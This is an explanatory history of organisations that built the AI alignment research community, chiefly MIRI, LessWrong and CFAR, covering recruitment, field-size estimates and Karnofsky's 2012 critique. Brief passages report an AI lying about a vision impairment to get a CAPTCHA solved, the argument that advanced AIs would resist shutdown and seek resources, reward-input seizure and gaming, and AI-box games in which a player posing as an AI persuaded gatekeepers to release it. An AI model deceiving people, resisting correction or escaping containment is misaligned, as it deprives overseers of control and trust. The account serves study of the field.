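# Organisations founded to work on AI risk and how they built the alignment research community

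## AI risk, alignment and the communities involved

Since 2000 a small number of organisations have recruited, taught and paid people to study how advanced artificial intelligence could go catastrophically wrong. When the earliest began, no university department taught the subject. The founders of these early organisations looked for newcomers on mailing lists and blogs. Later organisations ran workshops, courses and fellowships, whose alumni went on to work in charities, governments and AI companies. It is hard to establish how far these organisations created the field and how far they gathered people who would have joined it anyway.

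### The risk and the technical problem

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this could happen: people could lose control of the future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a dangerous group could use AI to take and keep unprecedented power. The organisations that began the field worried mostly about loss of control, especially to a superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

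Concern about AI risk is older than the organisations founded to work on it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Samuel Butler raised the possibility in 1863 that intelligent machines would eventually supplant humans as the dominant form of life. The timeline credits the statistician I. J. Good with the 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer machine, and so on. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (a difficult condition to meet).

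Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains, alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morality. An aligned system might still be too weak to do what its user wants, or it might faithfully serve a scammer. AI safety is the wider field, which includes alignment, testing, security and related governance work.

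An AI system can be misaligned even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, engineers who want clean floors might reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no litter. The robot could collect the same reward by sweeping the litter behind a cupboard or covering the lens, because the engineers rewarded a measurement that doesn't always match what they wanted. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) describes the same problem on a larger scale, with robots built to make people happy taking over much of the world in order to do so. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its stock example, the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything within reach into them.

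An AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous because it might resist correction. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because it would achieve less of its aim if it lacked resources or were switched off. *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), an 80,000 Hours article, opens with an incident from early 2023 in which an AI system that could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites, hired a human worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system replied that it had a vision impairment. The system used deception to complete a task, but the incident does not show that it had the wrong goal. The article's larger claim, that future systems may undermine their safeguards and disempower humanity,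 rests on argument about more capable systems.

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, and some have changed their minds. For most of the 2010s, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, many people in AI thought that alignment might have to work on the first attempt or humanity would not survive. That view has since weakened, because language models pick up a fair grasp of human values from the enormous quantities of human writing they learn from, and because companies have released them in small steps, which leaves room to find and fix mistakes. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the oldest organisation in the field, still fears that there is too little time to learn by trial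 and error. The older organisations built their teaching around the first-attempt view, which was one position among several.

### Four overlapping communities

Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities. In the 1990s many of them argued on email lists. The best known was Extropians, where Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote. According to Timelines Wiki, AI safety stayed close to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012, and the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn supplied much of the early money. The two movements drew apart after 2013.

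The rationalist community is a group of people who study how to reason better. They gathered around LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on Hanson's blog. AI was one of the site's main topics from the beginning, so readers who came for the essays on probability could also become interested in the argument about superintelligence.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Much of its early attention went to global poverty. Some members came to think that preventing human extinction would do even more good, and the movement's ties with AI safety strengthened from about 2013. It later became the largest source of charitable money for AI safety.

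Academic machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data, was much bigger than the other three communities and mostly ignored them for years. This began to change in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by machine-learning researchers, restated several of the worries about AI as problems that researchers could study with experiments. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, the same year.

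The same names recur across these communities. Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000, began writing for Hanson's blog in 2006 and contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom led an institute at Oxford whose staff mixed with the early effective altruists in the city. These ties among leading figures do not show how much the ordinary members overlapped. Many machine-learning researchers have worked on safety without reading LessWrong, and many effective altruists still care mainly about malaria or farm animals. These four communities also do not include everyone who worries about AI. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

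### Recruiting without departments

In 2005, a student who worried about superintelligence had perhaps two organisations to write to, and neither gave degrees in the subject. A student who wants to become a chemist, by contrast, can take a degree, find a doctoral supervisor and apply for advertised posts. A chemistry department makes the subject visible, teaches it, tests students, vouches for graduates and pays researchers.

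The organisations had to find and train researchers themselves, usually taking on one part of the job at a time. They attracted readers with blogs and books, taught them in reading groups and courses, and selected among them through workshops and application exercises. Fellowships then paid them for a few months while an established researcher supervised a project. People in the field call all this field-building, meaning work that increases the number, skill or coordination of researchers, as distinct from the research itself. A reference from a known mentor came to serve some of the purposes that a doctorate serves in other fields.

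This arrangement was quick and open to outsiders. It also left recruitment, teaching and assessment to a few people who already agreed that the danger was real, with no examiner from another department to object. Much of the criticism of the network stems from this.

There are now more alternative routes into the field. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists research programmes, residencies, policy tracks and courses that accept people from outside the universities and the companies' usual hiring channels, and notes that most still require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Applications open briefly, once or twice a year. Supervisors are harder to add than programmes, because an experienced researcher can supervise only a few beginners at a time.

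The table gives the main organisations in order.

| Year | Organisation | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2013 | Research non-profit that first aimed to build "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to be good for humans |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Research institute at Oxford; closed in 2024 |
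| 2009 | LessWrong | Website and forum of the rationalist community |
| 2010 | DeepMind | AI company, later part of Google |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours | Career advice from within effective altruism |
| 2012 | Center for Applied Rationality | Workshops on reasoning |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy, conferences and grants |
| 2015 | OpenAI | AI company, originally a non-profit laboratory |
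| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | University research group at Berkeley |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Grant-maker, which made AI safety a focus area that year |
| 2018 | AI Safety Camp | Short projects for newcomers |
| 2021 | Anthropic | AI company that former OpenAI staff started |
| 2021 | MATS | Research fellowship with mentors |
| 2022 | BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses |

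By late 2026 the AI companies were running their own entry routes into the field. Larkin lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

### How many people work on it

The most carefully explained estimate of the field's size dates from January 2023. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours put it at about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He included only work aimed directly at existential risk from AI and left out anyone still training for it. He made the estimate three times, from three different starting points.

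| Starting point | Technical research: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, including a share of academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Stephen McAleese's estimate by organisation | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which keeps the largest from dominating. That gives roughly 312 technical researchers and 107 others, or about 420 in all, which he rounded. The mean estimates for technical researchers differ by a factor of three, and the highest comes from the method that makes the most allowance for academics, so most of the uncertainty is about whom to include. He spent about two days on the work and expected that more time would not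 change any practical decision. He also warned that the rise from his previous figure of 300 reflected a better estimate rather than new recruits.

David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, objected to the category of people "directly working on x-risks" (existential risks). He pointed out that many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work, and that there is little agreement about which work reduces the risk. Leaving those researchers out of a count may also give them the impression that they do not belong.

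A tally by organisation for September 2025 counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The headcounts come from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, with guesses where those sources are incomplete. The tally omits university researchers who do not use the label "AI safety" and many Chinese groups. It also lists one organisation twice and includes staff at institutes that study AI and society in general, some of whom have little to do with catastrophic risk. Because the tally uses a looser definition than Hilton's earlier figure of 400, comparing the two exaggerates any growth.

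Growth over a longer period is even harder to interpret. Transformer reports about 100 full-time researchers in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025. The later figure matches the technical half of the 2025 tally and may well derive from it, in which case it is not independent confirmation. The growth curves accompanying that tally assume that each organisation had its present staff from the year it opened, which makes the early totals too high. DeepMind, for example, appears with thirty safety researchers in 2010. 80,000 Hours now refers to "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI, which is a broader category.

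Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026, but there is a partial one. In early 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for their safety headcounts. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm identified 373 full-time safety staff among the four companies' more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low but offered no others. Anthropic said that all its key teams did safety work and that its own figure, 119, "materially understates" the total. The 2025 tally had counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Glass.ai used a far wider definition, which included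 product security, the effects of chatbots on users' mental health and people who report bugs for a reward, so the difference between 40 and 119 is weak evidence of hiring.

Knowing the field's size to within an order of magnitude is enough to judge the organisations. A programme that brings in twenty capable researchers matters a good deal in a field of a few hundred people, but it would need to bring in many more to matter as much in a field of several thousand.

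### What would show that an organisation made a difference

The quantity of interest is a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what its participants would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so all evidence of this effect is indirect.

The most common evidence of influence is testimony, such as a researcher's recollection that an essay or a workshop changed her plans. If she names the essay, the year and the decision that followed, she can show how the influence worked, which statistics cannot do. Such accounts don't establish how often this happened, because people who left the field rarely write them, and those who stayed have reasons to be grateful or to make the story neater than it was.

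An alumni survey with the same questions for every participant can show what share now work in AI safety and what share believe they would have done so anyway. The results depend heavily on the response rate, because alumni who left the field are also the least likely to reply. Participants' answers about what they would have done otherwise are informed guesses.

Career records, such as staff pages, author lists and LinkedIn profiles, can show that a person attended a course one year and joined a company's safety team the next, without relying on memory or goodwill. They cannot show that the course led to the job, because someone who applies to an AI safety fellowship is already interested in AI safety and might have got the job through a doctorate or a friend.

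Comparing participants with rejected applicants deals with part of that difficulty. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them work in the field three years later. If 50 of the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also work there, the estimated effect is 30 people, not 80. The comparison has to use near misses because selectors choose the applicants they expect to succeed, and the strongest would have outperformed the weakest even without the fellowship. Near misses still differ somewhat from those admitted, so a lottery among equally good candidates would give a cleaner comparison. Some rejected applicants will also have joined a similar programme elsewhere, which makes the fellowship look less effective than it would if they had received no training.

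None of these methods solves the further problem that, if employers have a fixed number of posts, a fellow who gets one may have displaced another good candidate. In that case, the fellowship changed the fellow's career but did not enlarge the field.

Some organisations have no applicants to compare. Anyone could read LessWrong, so there is no group of rejected readers, and the same is true of a book or a public lecture. In these cases the evidence has to come from testimony and from dated records that can corroborate it, showing when somebody first posted, what they published next and who hired them.

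## The Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" in its name is the point when machines more intelligent than people begin to drive technological change. Yudkowsky was twenty and had already published more than one version of a design for such a machine. The Atkinses supplied the money. The institute's director later said that it spent most of the next twelve years gathering supporters and did comparatively little research.

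### From faster AI to safer AI

The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now says its founders originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It dates the change of aim to 2000–2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a separate problem. Other accounts date the change to 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley. Neither date fits neatly with the institute's tax filings, which, according to the detailed secondary chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, stated its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

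In January 2000 Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity", and on 1 September, five weeks after the institute was founded, he declared large parts of it obsolete. A draft of his long essay "Creating Friendly AI" followed in April 2001. Yet in July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help people build advanced AI, and cancelled it in 2003. During these years, according to the chronology, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

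That last point probably reconciles the sources. Someone who expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right has no reason to choose between speed and safety, and wants the machine as soon as possible. The word "Friendly" on a tax form is compatible with that belief, and a charity files the form after the year it covers, so the wording doesn't establish what the founders intended in July 2000. MIRI's range of 2000–2003 fits the documents best. The institute had already been publishing on Friendly AI for almost four years when it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

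The institute put safety first but still intended to build AI itself. In 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, as director of research, and the next year it backed OpenCog, his project to create general AI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. As late as 2011 the institute's staff hoped to assemble a team that would build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. From 2010 its mission statement also included fostering "a research community focused on safe Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI).

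### Why the essays on reasoning came first

Yudkowsky first found recruits on SL4, an email list about superintelligence and other far-reaching technologies. People began posting to it in February 2000, before the institute was founded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about the future are. In March 2002 he played a game with Nathan Russell to test the claim that people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer. Yudkowsky played the AI and Russell played the gatekeeper, and Russell let him out. Two other gatekeepers also let him out, one in July 2002 and one in August 2005. Members of this small community debated the games, although three games between people cannot show much about a superintelligence.

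The SL4 mailing list did not supply the institute with enough people. On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky told the list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent, according to the summary of his message in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's current description of his essays as field-building was written much later, but this message suggests that he had recruitment in mind years before he wrote most of them.

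Yudkowsky's account of the job helps explain why he wanted readers who reasoned well before he wanted readers who knew about AI. In 2012 he wrote that a Friendly AI programmer has to look at the equations defining a machine and see what it would do in the world. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which receives its reward as an input. Someone with the right skill can see from the equations that AIXI would try to take control of that input. Yudkowsky complained that most would-be designers responded to such a demonstration by explaining that they had meant something else. No university certified people in noticing this kind of mistake, and essays on how people deceive themselves were one way to find those who might be good at it.

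Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, gave a more practical reason in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). A serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and able, altruistic people who cared about AI risk. The institute had neither until shortly before he wrote, so it set out to build an audience that might provide both.

### From reader to visiting fellow

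The economist Robin Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it to write much of the book in public. His posts became the Sequences, several hundred essays on probability, self-deception, evolution, morality and AI, which he finished in April 2009. Late in 2008 he and Hanson debated on the blog whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it would outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson knew the argument for this well and disagreed with it at length.

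LessWrong opened in February 2009 and let readers publish posts as well as comment. Users voted on each other's writing, and the votes added up to a score called karma. The Singularity Institute had no admissions office to assess people, as a university does, but its staff could use the site to see how strangers argued and how the community rated them before meeting them.

The institute had started taking summer interns in June 2008. In 2009 it added the Visiting Fellows Program, which brought people to live and work with the staff for a few weeks to a few months. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the staff about the programme in February 2011. According to his published notes (Karnofsky, 2011), fellows received room and board, a few people also received $1,500 a month, and the whole programme cost about $15,000 a month. At that rate it would have taken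 more than a third of the institute's annual spending of roughly $500,000. The staff reported that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations.

The fellows tried to model what "friendliness" would mean in a machine, and they worked on decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. They also thought about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected other civilisations, and what it implies about humanity's chances of spreading through space. That version of the programme ended in March 2011, and the institute replaced it with a summer "Rationality Bootcamp".

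Participants disagreed about the fellowship's purpose. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique, one person recalled that the fellowship was meant to sort people into useful roles, including managing the institute. A former fellow replied that nobody had told him so. By his account, the staff scored fellows on an internal points system that rewarded LessWrong karma and conference papers but not organisational improvements, and the only administrative work that counted was cleaning the house or giving people lifts. When he offered to help run the institute, someone told him he was "too competent" and should start another business instead.

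His story is one person's recollection. In it, Yudkowsky's essays attracted readers, LessWrong users rated one another's writing, and the fellowship rewarded people for those ratings. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that many fellows first came across the institute through LessWrong and calls the programme a key method of recruiting researchers, but gives no numbers for either claim. The programme also had no comparison group, so the evidence for its effect on the supply of researchers is testimony.

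The institute also reached a different group through fiction. From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Later surveys found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first encountered it through the novel. Muehlhauser also credited the novel with catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists around the world, though he gave no figures.

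### Three people who joined

Muehlhauser, who wrote on LessWrong as "lukeprog", arrived as an intern in April 2011. The institute hired him as a research fellow in September and made him executive director in November. It had been paying him well before anyone knew he would lead it. He had never managed anything and recalled, in the comments on Karnofsky's critique, that he had been reluctant to take the post. For each problem, he read what experts had written, asked people who had already solved it, and did as they advised. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation himself.

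Amy Willey Labenz began as an intern in September 2009. Two months later she discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. By the end of the year she was chief compliance officer, and in April 2010 she became chief operating officer. Her case, like Muehlhauser's, is evidence that the institute would give responsibility to newcomers without conventional credentials, but not that it was good at producing researchers.

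Carl Shulman comes closer to that. He was the gatekeeper in the 2005 game, and by early 2011 he and Anna Salamon were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. In 2012 he was developing a paper on the case for AI risk with Muehlhauser, Nick Beckstead and Paul Christiano. These records give dates but not Shulman's own explanation, so they don't establish whether the game, the essays or something else drew him to the subject.

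### The Singularity Summits and the early donors

The Singularity Summit, an annual conference, reached people who might never have joined a mailing list. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil started the conference with Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel. The first Summit was a one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Some later Summits lasted two days, and the location moved between the Bay Area and New York. The programme covered brain–computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Speakers included Douglas Hofstadter, Rodney Brooks, Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in 2010.

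By 2011 the Summit was making a small profit. When Muehlhauser defended its value the following year, he named two people it had brought in: Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote a long academic paper on the singularity. In a published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Jaan Tallinn also valued the Summit as a place to spread the institute's ideas. Speaking at a conference is weak evidence of support, however. Karnofsky observed in 2011 that many impressive people had some loose connection with the institute but that few explicitly endorsed its mission.

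Thiel was the institute's first large outside donor. Over the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisers. Five years later, the staff told Karnofsky that the institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or between a third and a half of the total. The money funded a small operation that paid Yudkowsky $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000.

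Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor after trying to refute the argument. According to the staff, he spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal and found no one. This was a limited test of the argument, since it was brief and confined to one region. In December 2010 he and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000. Tallinn's endorsement mattered to outsiders such as Karnofsky, who said that a conversation with Tallinn might help to change his mind.

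### Holden Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell (2010) had published Karnofsky's first verdict in June 2010. He did not think the institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good, but he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Summit. On 11 May 2012, after the interviews and long discussions with supporters, he posted a much fuller assessment on LessWrong. Reviewers of his draft included Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky considered existential risk a promising cause for philanthropy, but he objected to the institute's plan and doubted its ability to carry it out.

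Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had succeeded in building an immensely powerful AI, had what it considered an airtight argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had had a hundred of the world's most qualified people check that argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, the programmers' values might have consequences nobody had foreseen, or the AI might start from a faulty picture of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and that there would be no second attempt if this one failed.

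Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and said that the institute had spent much of its effort persuading people of that. He argued that if no safer route existed, even a modest reduction in the risk was worth having, so this objection depended on whether Karnofsky could point to a safer route.

Karnofsky thought an advanced AI could be built to advise its users without acting on its own, and he called this tool AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then shows its user the calculation and the likely consequences of A, whereas the agent carries out A. Most software already keeps the calculation separate from the action,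 he argued, so programmers could leave out the instruction to act. He thought a powerful tool could even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He also argued that the Singularity Institute, by assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent, was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

Yudkowsky answered this part himself. He argued that a tool that could plan at a superhuman level would need most of the same machinery as an agent, including a model of the world and a way to search among plans, so the same specialists would have to make it safe. He also argued that displaying a plan for the user to judge was harder than it sounded. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and no human can check how the protein folds, the user has to take the advice on trust. If the designers instead have the tool choose whatever plan will leave its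 user happiest, it may favour a plan that gets the user to take drugs. He added that neither the founders of AI research nor the field's leading textbook had presented tool AI as the obvious solution, so the institute had not been negligent in leaving it unanswered.

A systems administrator in the comments made a simpler point from his own work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would give it the power to act so that he no longer had to attend to it. AI companies have since done much the same with chatbots. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of this argument, in which rival teams build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that people reckless enough to do so were unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security to stop them from launching such systems. His reply is fair for reckless developers, but it does not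 address careful ones who hand over control gradually.

Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that it relied on a long chain of assumptions. Ordinary software might change the world so much before AGI arrived that work from 2012 would no longer apply, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted a group of experts who could judge, as the technology changed, which research would still be useful, and that it was not betting on one theory. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened the objection, but he thought it raised the standard for the institute as a whole, because the vaguer an organisation's task, the more a donor has to rely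 on the exceptional quality of its people.

He was not impressed, and thought the institute's public arguments were weak for an organisation that aimed to raise awareness. Its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed from their speeches to disagree with it. It had passed up chances to test itself against outside standards, such as by developing a commercial product or winning a prestigious award. The staff worked mainly on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and had few publications. He also took the theft, equal to 22% of the 2009 budget, as a sign of poor hiring or poor controls.

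Karnofsky's longest criticism of the organisation was about the common belief among its staff and supporters that they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and agreed with nearly all of what he read. But he wrote that enjoyable, sensible essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play, and he looked for achievements instead. A group convinced of its superior reasoning might dismiss critics as irrational and hire people who already agreed with it. This is a serious worry about any organisation that recruits through its founder's essays, and the points system the former fellow described would not have guarded against it.

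Muehlhauser thought his colleagues were more rational than most people, but he conceded that they had often overestimated themselves, that the leaders had at times been "pretty irrational about organizational development", and that the institute had not tried very hard to win endorsements. Someone at the institute explained in a comment that the board had expected donors to punish it for going public about the theft but had reported the crime anyway, partly to be honest with them and partly to stop the thief from moving on to another charity.

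Both sides rejected the argument that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Philosophers call this Pascal's Mugging, because anyone could extract money by promising a large enough reward, however implausible. The institute's leaders maintained that its chances were not tiny. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on the tiny-chance argument. If his memory is right, the institute raised at least some of its money through an argument its leaders rejected.

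Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside in a fund for future organisations, partly to give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser objected that the improvements Karnofsky wanted cost money, and that reforming an institute with an audience and years of experience would be easier than starting again.

### What changed afterwards

The institute had begun some of the reforms before the critique appeared. It had published a strategic plan, started monthly progress reports and consolidated its bank accounts, with three or four people checking them regularly. On 8 May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's post, it announced that its rationality training would move to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Karnofsky praised the new leadership and expected some improvement.

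The larger changes came in the following months. In November 2012 the institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, a week of mathematics intended to advance the theory itself. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December and took its present name in January 2013. These changes addressed the complaint that its activities had little to do with its goals. But Muehlhauser had been arguing for a shift towards research since before the critique, so Karnofsky may have sped up the change without causing it.

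Holden Karnofsky was not immediately persuaded by the institute. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he was still asking its leaders who was doing what in October 2013. His view of the risk itself changed more. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he first met the idea in 2007. He had long guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that one might be the difference between tools and agents. He gave up that guess as he got to know the machine-learning community and saw how it received *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he now led, gave the institute $500,000.

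## MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality from 2012

At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute, soon to become MIRI, began to put mathematics ahead of publicity. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it asked donors to support the move from "a movement-building phase into a research phase". The institute needed people who could prove theorems about machines that did not yet exist. It trained them mostly by having them work on unsolved problems with its own researchers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over the institute's classes on reasoning, helped to run the longer programmes.

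### A week of mathematics

In November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent a week working together at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley. The staff mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether a group working this way could make progress on the problem they had chosen. They saw only a small chance of a significant result in one week, but reported that the group got one.

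The problem was self-reference, because a formal system that can refer to the truth of its own sentences runs into versions of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). MIRI (2013) reported that the four had avoided many of these paradoxes by having the system assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. MIRI planned three weeks of work for the second workshop, in April 2013, and invited eight more people for the first nine days.

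Four more workshops followed that year. Thirteen people attended the December workshop, including the mathematical physicist John Baez and several mathematicians from Harvard and Princeton. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so this time the participants wrote up their results during the week and in the days just after it. Fallenstein (2013) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that the aim was to write while the ideas still felt fresh. MIRI's *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013) lists the seven short reports that resulted.

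### How a machine could trust its successor

Much of this work concerned a puzzle about machines that build better machines. Suppose a cautious machine acts only after it has proved that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same T. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because the reason for building the successor is that it will find actions the first machine could not. It has to reason in general terms:

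1. The successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The problem is in the second step. Here □P means "T proves P", where P is the claim that a particular action is safe. To trust the successor, the first machine has to prove □P → P, meaning that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The first machine can therefore prove this only for actions that T already proves safe, so it can't have a general guarantee.

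In a better-known special case, P is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem generalises this result to every statement P.

The machine could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms, which T can prove trustworthy. But the successor then faces the same problem and has to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last, despite having faster hardware. In one of the December 2013 reports, Benya Fallenstein described an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so the chain need not run out. Another report, Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox", concerned the opposite danger, that a machine might trust its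 successor too readily. If a machine's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, it could reason each day that tomorrow's version will press it, and so never press it at all.

Newcomers who worked on such a problem learned to turn a vague worry, such as whether an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, into a statement that someone could prove or refute. Yudkowsky had hoped to find a similar skill among readers of his essays. But practical AI systems do not prove that their actions are safe before acting, so the value of the exercise depends on whether the simplified machine has anything important in common with a real one.

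MIRI called this kind of mathematics agent foundations and its core "highly reliable agent design". Besides trust in successors, it covered logical uncertainty, or how to assign a probability to a mathematical claim before anyone has worked it out, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7. It also covered decision theory for agents whose choices other agents can predict or copy. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* justified the emphasis partly on the grounds that, of the three challenges MIRI had identified, highly reliable agent design offered the most questions that researchers could work on immediately.

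### From a local group to a job

MIRI also paid for groups elsewhere to run workshops, under the name MIRIx. These could be very small. In *MIRIxUW workshop report*, Eisenstat (2015) described a day in February 2015 when he and three others read papers on logical uncertainty, spending most of their time on one by Christiano. That paper drew on logic, computability theory, information theory and optimisation, and Eisenstat thought logic was the most important of these to learn.

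Three months later Sam Eisenstat, then working at Twitter, attended the first of six introductory workshops that MIRI held in Berkeley that summer. At each one, about ten people, including staff, spent three days discussing open problems in one topic and beginning projects. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists him at UC Berkeley in November 2016, at Google in March 2017 and at MIRI by that November. He therefore went from a reading group to the staff in nearly three years, and had other options along the way.

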